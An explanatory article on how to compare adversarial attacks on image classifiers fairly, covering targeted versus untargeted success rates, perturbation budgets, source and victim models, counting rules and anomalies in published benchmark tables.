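# How to compare adversarial attacks fairly: targeted and untargeted goals, source and victim models, and training cost against per-input cost

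## What does an attack paper measure, and why do two papers' numbers disagree?

An adversarial attack deliberately alters an input so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the most studied case, the model is an image classifier, which assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, and the attacker changes the pixel values so slightly that a person still sees the original picture. Researchers use such attacks to find weaknesses before a model goes into use. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see. Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reached its goal, and use it to rank a new attack above older ones.

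Such a ranking can mislead, as two figures from a recent benchmark show. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred attacks and tested them under common settings. They report an average success rate of 75.07% for an attack named LTP and 41.3% for one named Everywhere. Both averages cover the same thirteen models, with the same limit on how far the image may change, but they don't establish that LTP is nearly twice as strong.

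The two figures are not directly comparable because they measure different goals. LTP's figure is an untargeted rate, which counts an image if the model gives any wrong label. Everywhere's is a targeted rate, which counts an image only if the model gives one particular wrong label, chosen beforehand. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* that the targeted goal is harder on a model the attacker has never seen. The two attacks also differ in the computation they need. LTP is a neural network, trained in advance, that produces each adversarial example in a single pass. Everywhere runs a new optimisation for each image, and Wang and colleagues allow targeted attacks of this kind 300 steps per image.

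Comparing only attacks with the same goal removes most of the apparent gap. The same benchmark includes two targeted attacks that use networks trained in advance, TTP and M3D, which average 29.9% and 46.8%. Everywhere's average falls between theirs. Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons across categories of attack may be misleading, and they put LTP and Everywhere in different categories.

### Budget, access and transfer

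An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with another picture. Papers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attack may make. For images, it is usually a cap on the change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so under the benchmark's budget of 16/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. If δ is the pattern of changes added to the image, the condition is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that the largest entry of δ, ignoring its sign, must not exceed ε. A larger budget lets any attack change the image more, so success rates at ε = 10 and ε = 16 are not directly comparable.

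The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute how the model's output responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this information. Some black-box attackers can send queries and see either scores for the possible labels or only the predicted label. Others get no answers before the final attempt, so they usually use a transfer attack.

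A transfer attack involves two models. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a source model that they can compute with freely (many papers call it the surrogate or substitute), and then tries it on the victim model, where the success rate is measured. The example may not fool the victim. According to Suya and colleagues, whether it does depends on how similar the two models' decision boundaries are (the borders between inputs that receive different labels), and on whether the attack finds something more general than a quirk of the source.

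### The gradient-sign attack

Most of the attacks in this literature descend from one short formula, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x^{adv} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\{\, x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)) \,\}$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its true label and *f* the model the attacker computes with, which in a transfer attack is the source model. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε then moves each pixel value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. The operator Π with the subscript ε clips any values outside the permitted range back into it.

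The whole attack costs one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. It is crude, because the gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of the original image and the attack takes one large leap on the strength of it. The iterated version, which Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, credit to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

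$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\{\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y)) \,\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

The index *t* counts the steps, and α is the step size. In the benchmark, α is 1.6/255 and untargeted attacks take ten steps, so a pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step just reaches the budget of 16/255. Targeted attacks use the same step size but take 300 steps. Clipping still keeps each pixel's change within the budget, so the extra steps only give the attack more chances to correct its direction. A targeted attack also replaces *y* with the chosen class and changes the sign in front of α to a minus, because the attacker wants to lower the loss for that class.

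Taking more steps makes an attack stronger on its source model but not necessarily on other models, so the success rate on the source model (the white-box rate) is a poor guide to transfer. With the network ResNet-50 as the source, the benchmark's one-step attack fools ResNet-50 itself on 49.2% of images, and the iterated attack fools it on 99.6%. On another network, VGG-16, the one-step attack does better, with 54.6% against 36.5%. Averaged over all thirteen models, the rates are 30.3% for the one-step attack and 27.7% for the iterated one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the longer search exploits peculiarities of ResNet-50 that other models do not share. Adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, raises the iterated attack's rate to 57.9% on VGG-16 and 38.3% on average, and many of the later attacks in the benchmark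 build on that version.

### Three ways of producing a perturbation

The iterated formula is an example of per-input optimisation, which runs a separate search for each attacked image. Everywhere also works this way. At each step it cuts the image into a grid of sixteen blocks, picks nine at random, pads each to full size and passes them through the source model together with the whole image. The search pushes all ten towards the same chosen class. Zeng and colleagues reason that different models attend to different regions to recognise a class, so an attack that plants evidence for the class in every region is more likely to place some where the victim attends. An attacker with a suitable source model can start immediately, but the search for one image does not shorten the search for the next.

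A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image. The early method for finding one goes through a collection of images and keeps adjusting the pattern until it pushes as many of them as possible across a decision boundary. The attacker then only has to add the pattern to each new image, which requires no model, but the same pattern has to work for every image. On the Ecosyste.ms page for *X-TransferBench*, a library of such patterns that accompanies a 2025 conference paper, the developers claim that the patterns work on virtually any input, across models and tasks.

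The remaining approach trains an attack generator, a network that takes an image and returns an adversarial version of it. One example is LTP, from Nakka and Salzmann's *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021). They trained the generator on up to 1.2 million images to push the source model's intermediate features, the patterns of activity in its middle layers, as far as possible from those of the clean image. They chose the middle layers because different networks tend to respond there to similar things, such as textures, whereas the last layers are more particular to each network. Once trained, the generator needs one forward pass per image, and clipping keeps its output within ε. Unlike a universal perturbation, the change depends on the image. LTP is still a point of reference, and *NAT* (2025) starts from an analysis of it, finding that it disturbs a few of the source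 model's neurons heavily and leaves most of them alone.

These approaches can overlap. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, describe a method with a trainable component that drifted towards one pattern for all images when its developers fitted it to a large number of them, unintentionally producing a universal perturbation. But it is still clear whether an attacker repeats most of the work for each image or does it once beforehand, and that is the useful distinction for comparing how much computation attacks need.

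### Counting successes

Whatever produces the adversarial examples, a paper has to turn them into a percentage. Wang and colleagues use

$$ASR = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big)$$

where *f* is now the victim model, *A* is the set of adversarial examples and |*A*| their number. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The numerator is therefore the number of adversarial examples to which the victim gives a label other than the true one, and the denominator is the number of adversarial examples tried. This is the untargeted rate. For the targeted rate the condition changes to f(xᵢᵃᵈᵛ) = yᵢᵗ, with yᵢᵗ the class chosen for that image; the denominator stays as it is.

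Other papers use similar names for different measures. Nakka and Salzmann report a fooling rate, the percentage of images whose predicted label changes after the attack, whether or not the earlier prediction was right. Gu and colleagues take only the examples that fooled the source model and use the same name for the share that also fool the victim.

An invented example of an attack on 1,000 images shows how much these numbers can differ. The victim model mislabels 100 of the images before the attack and gives them the same wrong labels afterward. The attack makes it mislabel 300 more, for a total of 400. On the source model, 500 of the adversarial examples succeed, and the victim mislabels 350 of those 500.

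| Counting rule | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 400 wrong labels | 1,000 images | 40% |
| Nakka and Salzmann | 300 changed labels | 1,000 images | 30% |
| Gu and colleagues | 350 that fool both models | 500 that fool the source | 70% |

The first two rows give the same number if the experimenter attacks only images that the victim labels correctly before the attack. Suya and colleagues take this to be the usual practice in the black-box work they survey. The third row is close to the first when the attack fools the source model almost every time, as the iterated attack does. The one-step attack fails on about half the images even on its own source model, so the choice of denominator could matter a good deal there.

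Images that a model misclassifies before any attack probably inflate untargeted success rates in the benchmark as well. One of the thirteen models was adversarially trained, meaning that its developers trained it on adversarial examples to make it resistant to them. Against this model, the untargeted attacks that differ only in how they use the gradient all score between 39.7% and 49.7%, although their averages over the thirteen models range from 27.7% to 77.5%. The most likely explanation is that the model mislabels about four in ten unmodified images, which count as successes for even a weak attack. Targeted attacks benefit much less from these errors because a mislabeled image will rarely have the chosen label, and Everywhere, which is targeted, scores 0.2% on the same model.

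### What has to match

The papers that introduced the two attacks in the opening comparison report different figures from the benchmark's. Nakka and Salzmann's 2021 paper gives LTP an average of 86.8% on victims other than the source, with a budget of 10. The benchmark average is only 75.07%, despite a larger budget of 16, because the benchmark includes harder victims. All the victims in the 2021 test were convolutional networks, the older design of image classifier, and LTP averages about 99% on the benchmark's four convolutional networks. It averages about 79% on the benchmark's four vision transformers, a newer design, and about 53% on its five defended models.

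Everywhere is an addition to other attacks, so even its own paper reports different success rates depending on which attack it is added to. With ResNet-50 as the source and four other networks as victims, Zeng and colleagues report an average targeted success rate of 36.8% when they add it to a plain iterative attack, and 69.8% when they add it to CFM, a stronger method that mixes in features from other images. Both figures come from 200 steps, while the benchmark uses 300.

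Even with the same budget and counting rule, two success rates are comparable only if four other things match. The first is the goal, targeted or untargeted. The second is the models, both source and victim. ResNet-50 is the benchmark's default source and is listed in the table with Everywhere's result, but the table with LTP's result lists no source. The third is the effort per input. A step count is only a rough guide to this, because one step of Everywhere sends ten images through the source model, while one step of a plain iterative attack sends one. The fourth is preparation, which is the easiest to overlook because the success rate doesn't reflect it. LTP needs a single forward pass per image, but only after training on up to 1.2 million other images.

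## Can a targeted success rate be compared with an untargeted one?

No single factor can scale up a targeted success rate to adjust for the harder goal and make it comparable with an untargeted one. The logical connection between the two goals sets only loose limits on how the rates can differ, and published results are spread widely within those limits.

### What logic allows

For an input that the victim model classifies correctly, a wrong class is reachable if some perturbation within the budget makes the model predict that class. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, because the model predicts a wrong class in both cases. An untargeted success exists exactly when at least one wrong class is reachable, since every wrong prediction is some particular class.

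Suppose there are *K* classes, and number the *K* − 1 wrong ones for each input. Let $p_t$ be the share of inputs on which wrong class *t* is reachable, and $p_{any}$ the share on which at least one wrong class is. Then

$$\max_t p_t \;\le\; p_{any} \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\; \sum_t p_t\Big)$$

Suppose a model has ten classes and an attacker can force each of the nine wrong ones on 10% of inputs. If the same inputs are vulnerable for every wrong class, an untargeted attack can succeed on only 10% of inputs. If no input is vulnerable to more than one wrong class, it can succeed on 90%. If vulnerability to one class is independent of vulnerability to another, it can succeed on 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. In all three cases, a targeted attack that picks one wrong class at random for each input would succeed on about 10%.

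With more classes, a given random-target success rate is compatible with a wider range of untargeted rates. ImageNet, the photo dataset behind most of these results, has 1,000 classes, so a random-target rate of 0.1% is compatible with any untargeted rate from 0.1% to 99.9%.

These limits concern which adversarial examples exist, but a paper reports only those its attack found, so measured rates can break them. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an attack named DeCoWA, which warps the image before computing each gradient, fools its own source model on 92.6% of images when any wrong label counts. Its targeted version reaches the chosen label on the same model on 100% of images, because it ran for 300 steps and the untargeted version ran for ten. The rule that targeted successes can't outnumber untargeted ones is sure to hold only when someone scores the same set of adversarial examples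 both ways.

### Who picks the target?

A targeted rate also depends on how the experimenter chose the classes. The ten-class example gives the extremes, assuming a perfect attack:

| Overlap between vulnerable inputs | Random target | Easiest target for each input | Hardest target for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Independent | 10% | 61% | almost 0% |
| None | 10% | 90% | 0% |

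The column for the easiest target is the untargeted rate again, because an attacker who may pick whichever class works has no targeted goal in any useful sense, even if each run aims at one class.

Some experimenters use the same small set of target classes, such as ten, for every image. This sensibly saves computation when an attack needs separate preparation for each class, but the result may not hold for the other 990 classes in a 1,000-class dataset. The reported rate also depends on whether the paper averages success over the ten classes or counts an image as a success if the attack reaches any of them. If the attack reaches each class on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, the average is 10% and the any-of-ten rate is about 65%.

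Some wrong classes can be much easier to reach than others, as an older experiment shows. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, one of them the gradient of the network VGG-16, and recorded how five classifiers relabelled it. Across that plane, no classifier gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. Along the gradient direction, all three ResNet models gave "orange" as their first wrong label, so "orange" would have been an easy target. The experiment covers only one image and one plane, and a longer search can leave the plane, but it explains why the one-step attack rarely hits a class chosen beforehand.

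In their main tests, Liu and colleagues hand-picked a target label for each image that was far in meaning from the true label. This probably made their targeted success rates lower than if they had allowed similar labels, such as another breed of dog for a picture of a dog. Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses a dataset that includes a target label for each image, so the targeted attacks in it at least have the same targets.

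### Aiming at classes in order to find any error

Some of the strongest tests of untargeted robustness aim at particular classes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposes a well-known example, AutoAttack, as a minimal white-box test for new defences. AutoAttack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, but two of its four component attacks run against nine target classes each.

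The choice makes sense because a search can get stuck. The most common white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), is essentially the iterated attack described earlier. It usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the true class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient is almost zero. Croce and Hein show this on a published defence whose gradients were zero at almost every pixel value. PGD made little progress, so the model looked robust. When they divided the model's raw class scores (its logits) by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions, the same attack gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

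They therefore propose a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. Its targeted form is

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the true class, $z_t$ that of the class aimed at, and $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. Raising this quantity lifts class *t* above the true class. Multiplying all the logits by the same number changes the top and the bottom of the fraction equally, so a defence can't flatten the gradient that way.

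The likely reason to aim at *t* even when any error counts is that the untargeted loss compares the true class with whichever wrong class currently scores highest, so the search can spend all its steps on a class that looks close but is out of reach. Separate runs with different targets try the wrong classes one by one. Nine targets cover every wrong class on a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

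It also takes a lot of computation. Each run takes 100 steps, so each of the two attacks needs up to 900 steps per image to cover nine targets. But across more than 50 published models, the full AutoAttack ensemble found lower robust accuracy (the share of inputs on which no attack succeeds) than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower.

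A transfer attacker can use only part of this method. A white-box tester sees which of the nine runs worked and keeps that one. Someone attacking an unseen victim model can't check this and has to submit one image. They can pick the target that was easiest on the source model, but it may not be the easiest on the victim.

### The gap in transfer attacks

Researchers have known for a decade that targeted adversarial examples transfer between models much less often than untargeted ones. Liu and colleagues built examples on one of five ImageNet classifiers and tested them on the other four, using 100 images that all five labelled correctly. The untargeted examples succeeded on 61% to 95% of images, depending on the pair of models. The targeted examples reached the chosen class on only 0% to 4%, although they always reached it on the model they were built on. Larger perturbations did not help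 the targeted examples transfer.

Building each example on four models at once considerably raised success on the fifth model, to between 11% and 46% for targeted attacks and between 94% and 100% for untargeted ones. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the typical change per pixel value was about 30 on the 0 to 255 scale for the targeted examples and about 17 for the untargeted ones.

In the same study, Liu and colleagues sent their targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. Of the examples built on VGG-16 alone, 57% drew labels irrelevant to the true content and 2% drew labels close to the target. For examples built on four models, these figures were 76% and 18%. Changing the source models therefore reduced the ratio between the two rates from more than 28 to about 4, with the same victim and the same set of photographs. The judgments were subjective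 because Clarifai used its own vocabulary of labels, but the ratio varied too much to be useful for converting one success rate into the other.

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) measured both goals on a much larger scale in *BlackboxBench*, with 29 attacks that query the victim and 30 transfer attacks. Their formulas for attackers who see the victim's scores show why the targeted goal is harder. An untargeted attacker has to close the gap between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class, and succeeds if any wrong class outscores the true one. A targeted attacker has to close the gap between the chosen class and the highest-scoring of all the others.

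For query attacks, Zheng and colleagues report the average and median number of queries alongside the success rate, and call an attack better only if it improves on both success and queries. By this standard, the same attacks lead for both goals. CISA has the highest success rate and the lowest average query count among attacks with access to only the predicted label, and MCG leads among those with access to scores. Among transfer attacks, the ranking depends on the goal. SIA comes first for untargeted attacks and Bayesian Attack for targeted ones, though the margin between the two is small. Among those that refine the optimisation, when the budget limits the overall size of the change rather than each pixel value, VT is best for untargeted attacks and NI-FGSM for targeted ones.

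### The same attack in both modes

In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran several attacks in both targeted and untargeted form, changing only the goal and the number of steps. Their published averages cover all thirteen models, including the source. The two right-hand columns are recalculated from their tables for the seven undefended models other than the source.

| Attack | Untargeted, 13 models | Targeted, 13 models | Untargeted, 7 victims | Targeted, 7 victims |
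|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 91.2% | 37.7% | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| L2T | 76.4% | 56.6% | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| DeCoWA | 74.4% | 23.8% | 81.8% | 25.9% |
| BSR | 74.0% | 23.6% | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| STM | 73.0% | 17.6% | 79.3% | 15.1% |

All five transform the image or the source model before computing gradients. In untargeted mode, L2T, DeCoWA and BSR are within four points of one another on the seven victims. In targeted mode, L2T keeps nine-tenths of its untargeted rate, while the other two keep about a third of theirs. On VGG-16 the ranking reverses between modes. DeCoWA, BSR and L2T score 98.7%, 96.8% and 95.1% untargeted, but 20.7%, 27.2% and 80.5% targeted. When all three attacks score above 95%, there is little room for a difference between them to show.

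It is unclear why L2T holds up so well. It learns which combination of transformations to apply as it runs, so it may benefit more than the other attacks from having 300 steps instead of ten, but this is a guess. The extra steps suggest that, for most of these attacks, the gap would be even wider if both versions ran for the same number of steps.

The L2T row is also hard to square with Wang and colleagues' commentary. They credit Everywhere with state-of-the-art performance in this category and say that attacks designed for the targeted goal generally outperform adapted untargeted ones. But L2T, an adapted untargeted attack, equals or beats Everywhere on all thirteen models. They may have meant that Everywhere is the best of the purpose-built attacks. Even so, comparing a targeted attack only with other purpose-built ones leaves out a strong baseline.

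### Where each rate starts

A success rate is easier to interpret if we know what a useless attack would score. In this benchmark, the floor for untargeted attacks on the adversarially trained model is about 40%. Most untargeted methods, not only the gradient-based attacks compared earlier, score between 38% and 51% on this model, whether they train a generator, alter the image or modify the source.

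The explanation that the floor comes from the model's errors on unaltered images is still an inference. Wang and colleagues' tables have no row for unaltered images. They define a benign sample as one that models classify correctly, which might suggest that they removed the errors first, but they describe no such filter. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* provides some support for the inference from a different experiment. In it, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50, using only images that every model in the comparison had labelled correctly before the attack. Seven attacks succeeded on 0.4% to 2.2% of these images, far below the 40% floor. The two results aren't directly comparable, however, because the budget in this experiment was a quarter of the benchmark's.

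If the explanation is right, a reader can make a rough correction. Let *r* be the reported rate and *e* the error on unaltered images, and assume that images the victim already mislabels stay mislabelled. The success rate on the images it had right is then

$$\frac{r - e}{1 - e}$$

With *e* set at 38%, chosen to lie just under the lowest scores, the correction lowers the plain iterated attack's success rate from 39.7% to about 3% and OPS's from 60.9% to about 37%. This makes OPS's success rate more than ten times that of the plain attack, up from about 1.5 times in the reported figures.

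The same errors barely affect targeted rates. If a model mislabelled 40% of the images and spread its errors evenly over the 999 wrong classes, only about 0.04% of the images would be assigned to the target class. Targeted averages in this benchmark have a different floor because they include the source model. An attack that always reached its target class on the source model and never on the other twelve would average 7.7%. The attack SU averages 10.8%, but 7.7 points of that come from the source model, ResNet-50, and it averages only 3.4% on the other twelve.

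### An odd row

The targeted results for OPS are unusual. In the table that contains Everywhere and L2T, OPS scores 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, while the other eight attacks score between 0.0% and 0.2%. It also scores 36.3%, 48.8% and 39.1% on three other defended models, where no other attack in the table exceeds 3%. Yet it scores only 13.0% to 34.3% on the undefended victims, which should be easier to attack.

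Wang and colleagues offer no explanation. The figure of 45.2% looks much more like an untargeted score on that model, slightly above its usual minimum. Perhaps the experimenters counted any wrong label as a success for the defended models in this row, or mixed up two sets of results. It is also possible that OPS is unusually effective against defended models, since in untargeted mode it beats nearly every other attack against them. But a targeted attack that does better against defences than against ordinary networks would be remarkable, and one would expect the paper to comment on it. The suspicion of an error is an inference from the pattern of numbers, and only a rerun could settle the question.

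The choice of victim models can change the ranking. In targeted mode, OPS leads DeCoWA and BSR by about 14 points on the thirteen-model average but trails both on the seven undefended victims.

### A stricter protocol

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) go further and argue that the usual test, an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255, overstates how well attacks transfer. They wanted to know whether defences of the same kind share weaknesses, so they needed to distinguish attacks that exploit something the two models have in common from perturbations so heavy that they spoil the picture for any model.

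Their main test is therefore untargeted with a budget of 4/255, small enough that plain damage to the image should matter less. They also run a targeted test with the full 16/255, reasoning that general damage will rarely push a model to one particular label. Each comparison uses 500 inputs that all its systems handle correctly before the attack, which removes the floor discussed above. They also run attacks between an ordinary and an adversarially trained model of the same architecture, to check that a similar design is not what makes examples transfer.

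The table gives their averages for examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested on three newer undefended networks. Both modes use ten steps. The last column shows how often the targeted version reached its target class on the source model.

| Attack | Untargeted, ε = 16/255 | Untargeted, ε = 4/255 | Targeted, ε = 16/255 | Targeted, ε = 16/255, on the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
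| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 73.0% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 64.4% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 61.8% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 27.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 100.0% |

The large drop doesn't quite establish the diagnosis. If heavy distortion alone were enough to fool the victims, PGD should also do well at 16/255, since it has the same budget, but it succeeds on only 6.2%. Perhaps the better attacks produce a more destructive kind of distortion. The natural check is to add random noise of the same size. Liu and colleagues did something close to this in 2016 and found that Gaussian noise transferred significantly worse than real attacks and never produced the target label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead changed the source model to an adversarially trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, and PGD's average success rate on ordinary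 victims rose to 78.5%. This shows that the usual test is very sensitive to the source model, but not that the successes are spurious.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the low targeted success rates mainly to poor transfer, not failed optimisation, because success on the source model often stays high. This is true of PGD and OPS, but AWT reaches the chosen class on its own source model only 13.6% of the time, and BFA only 27.0%. Since these two attacks usually fail even on the source model, their success rates on victim models give little evidence about transfer. Ten steps may be enough to move an input out of its true class but too few to move it into a particular other class.

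Testing attacks only on inputs that every model handles correctly is the least controversial part of the protocol, and Liu and colleagues had already done this. But these images are probably easier than average, and adding a model to the comparison can only shrink the set, so success rates measured on different sets are not strictly comparable.

### Which should be the main test?

The untargeted goal suits someone who wants to know whether a model is safe to rely on, because any error is a failure and the tester doesn't have to defend a choice of target. AutoAttack counts successes this way. But the count treats all errors alike, so mistaking one breed of terrier for another counts as much as mistaking a terrier for a bus. Scores against undefended victims at the usual budget also crowd together near the top.

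The targeted goal suits the study of transfer better, because accidental successes are rare and strong attacks separate clearly. It also fits an attacker who needs a specific outcome, such as being recognised as a particular person. But it stops distinguishing between attacks when defences begin to work. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, all the purpose-built targeted attacks score 0.2% or less on the adversarially trained model, so a reader can't tell which is closest to breaking it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tried the targeted goal with the small budget. Six of their seven attacks averaged 0.0% on the other models and OPS averaged 0.3%, and they advise against using that setting as the primary test.

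After running a targeted attack, an experimenter can also count how many of its examples received any wrong label, as Liu and colleagues did with Clarifai. This takes almost no extra work and gives an untargeted success rate. That rate probably understates what an attack designed for the untargeted goal would achieve, because the targeted attack optimized only for reaching one class.

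## How far do the source and victim models decide which attack looks best?

Two attacks with the same goal are still hard to compare if they used different source models or were tested on different victim models. Changing the models can multiply an attack's success rate several times and reverse which of two attacks ranks higher.

### Why transfer depends on the pair of models

Adversarial examples usually transfer better between models of similar design. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) built untargeted examples on seven source models and tried them on 18 victims. With plain PGD, 49.0% of the examples that fooled ResNet-50 also fooled DenseNet-121, but only 2.3% fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are both convolutional networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow.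 But design doesn't predict transfer precisely. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 both lack skip connections, yet the same examples fooled VGG-16 40.9% of the time and Inception-v3 12.2% of the time. Transfer also depends on direction: 10.2% of the examples built on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50, compared with 2.3% the other way.

Some victim models are easy to fool with examples from almost any source model. Yu and colleagues tested spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses instead of continuous values. One of these, converted from a ResNet-34, was fooled by 53.8% of the examples from ResNet-50 and 57.3% of those from ViT-B/16, two very different source models. Yu and colleagues suspect that tiny changes in the input can greatly change a spiking unit's output. A high success rate may therefore reflect a fragile victim more than a good match between source and victim.

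Two models with the same architecture can also behave differently because of how their developers trained them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, used three transformers with identical architecture, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, as sources. They tried adding SE, a technique that draws a prediction from every block of a transformer and attacks all of them together, to a strong baseline attack. On DeiT-B, SE raised the average success rate from 63.4% to 81.4%. On ViT-B, it lowered the rate from 67.3% to 64.1%. (Li and colleagues publish the accuracy that victims retain under attack. Because their victims classified every clean image correctly, the untargeted success rate is 100% minus that accuracy, and all their figures appear here in that form.)

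Papers that name "ResNet-50" as their source can be using different models. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a popular library of pretrained image models, has updated its ResNet weights using stronger data augmentation, and that the new versions are more robust. According to Suya and colleagues, attack success can drop significantly when the source's training data no longer overlaps heavily with the victim's. Most comparisons in this literature avoid this problem because both models were trained on ImageNet.

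Adversarial training can also make a model a better source. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 convolutional networks and transformers and found that perturbations from the adversarially trained ones transferred better. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences, had already recommended such sources. But the advantage depends on the attack. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one raised the plain iterated attack's success rate from 12.2% to 52.5%. With their strongest combination of input changes and momentum, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the better source, at 64.3% against 57.0%.

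An attacker can also build each example on several models at once. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the momentum attack averages 38.3% with ResNet-50 as its source and 66.8% with four convolutional networks together. But those four networks are among the thirteen models in the average, and they contribute 30.7 of the 66.8 points. On the nine models that neither version uses as a source, the average rises from 27.7% with one source to 52.2% with four. The extra sources clearly help, but they also require the attacker to have access to four models instead of one.

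### When the average includes the source

With a single source model, the effect on the average is smaller but can still change the ranking. Suppose a benchmark averages *n* models, one of which is the source. If an attack succeeds at rate *s* on the source and at an average rate *v* on the others, its published average is

$$\bar{r} = \frac{s + (n-1)\,v}{n}$$

An attack that transfers worse than a rival still has the higher average if its lead on the source is more than *n* − 1 times its deficit on the victims. Two targeted attacks in the benchmark, SU and IDAA, meet this condition. SU pushes the whole image and a random crop of it toward the same class. IDAA mixes local regions of adversarial images and adapts its step size for each region. The middle columns below are recalculated from the published rows.

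| Attack | ResNet-50, the source | 7 undefended victims | All 12 victims | Published average, 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| IDAA | 34.3% | 11.3% | 6.6% | 8.7% |

SU has the higher published average, but IDAA succeeds about twice as often on models that the attacker did not use. IDAA does better on every undefended victim and on all but one of the defended models. SU still leads the average because its 65.7-point lead on ResNet-50 exceeds its combined deficit on the twelve other models, which is about 38.5 points, or 3.2 per model.

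Wang and colleagues note in their commentary that SU overfits to its source. An iterated attack like IDAA, with 300 steps and full knowledge of the source, should reach its chosen class more than a third of the time, so the settings may not have suited it. If so, the 6.6% in its row probably understates how well it can transfer.

Most untargeted attacks in the benchmark succeed on the source model, ResNet-50, nearly every time, so including it raises their averages by similar amounts and rarely changes their order. Including the source is most likely to change the order when success on the victims is low and success on the source varies widely, as it does for targeted attacks.

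### Different sources in one table

A harder problem affects the benchmark's comparison of 27 model-related attacks, which change the source model or how gradients pass through it. Some start from ResNet-50, others start from the transformer ViT, and five (MTA, DSM, AGS, QAA and SETR) use source models that the attacks' developers trained. Wang and colleagues disclose this in the caption but list the averages for all 27 in a single column.

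The ResNet-50 column mixes white-box and transfer rates. Attacks such as IAA use ResNet-50 as their source, so IAA's 100% is a white-box rate. MTA's 68.7% is a transfer rate, unless its developers used the same ResNet-50 to train their source. Averaged over all thirteen models, IAA is slightly ahead of MTA, at 48.1% to 47.0%, but without the ResNet-50 column MTA leads by 45.2% to 43.7%.

Attacks built on ResNet-50 are also hard to compare with attacks built on ViT. TGR, which starts from ViT and dampens extreme gradients inside the transformer, averages 61.7%. CMF, which starts from ResNet-50 and mixes low-frequency image features, averages 60.7%. On the eleven models that neither attack uses as a source, CMF leads by 59.4% to 58.6%. TGR does better on all three remaining transformers (75.1% against 52.3% on Swin, for example), while CMF does better on VGG-16 and Inception-v3. This pattern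 could come from the attacks themselves, but the choice of source model would produce a very similar one.

Dropping columns can't separate the two explanations, because each attack appears with only one source. TGR manipulates parts that a convolutional network doesn't have, so an experimenter can't simply run it on ResNet-50. It would be more informative to run a plain attack on ViT too and measure how much TGR adds. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the source could matter a great deal here, since switching the source for plain PGD from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 raised its success rate on a Swin transformer from 2.9% to 14.0%.

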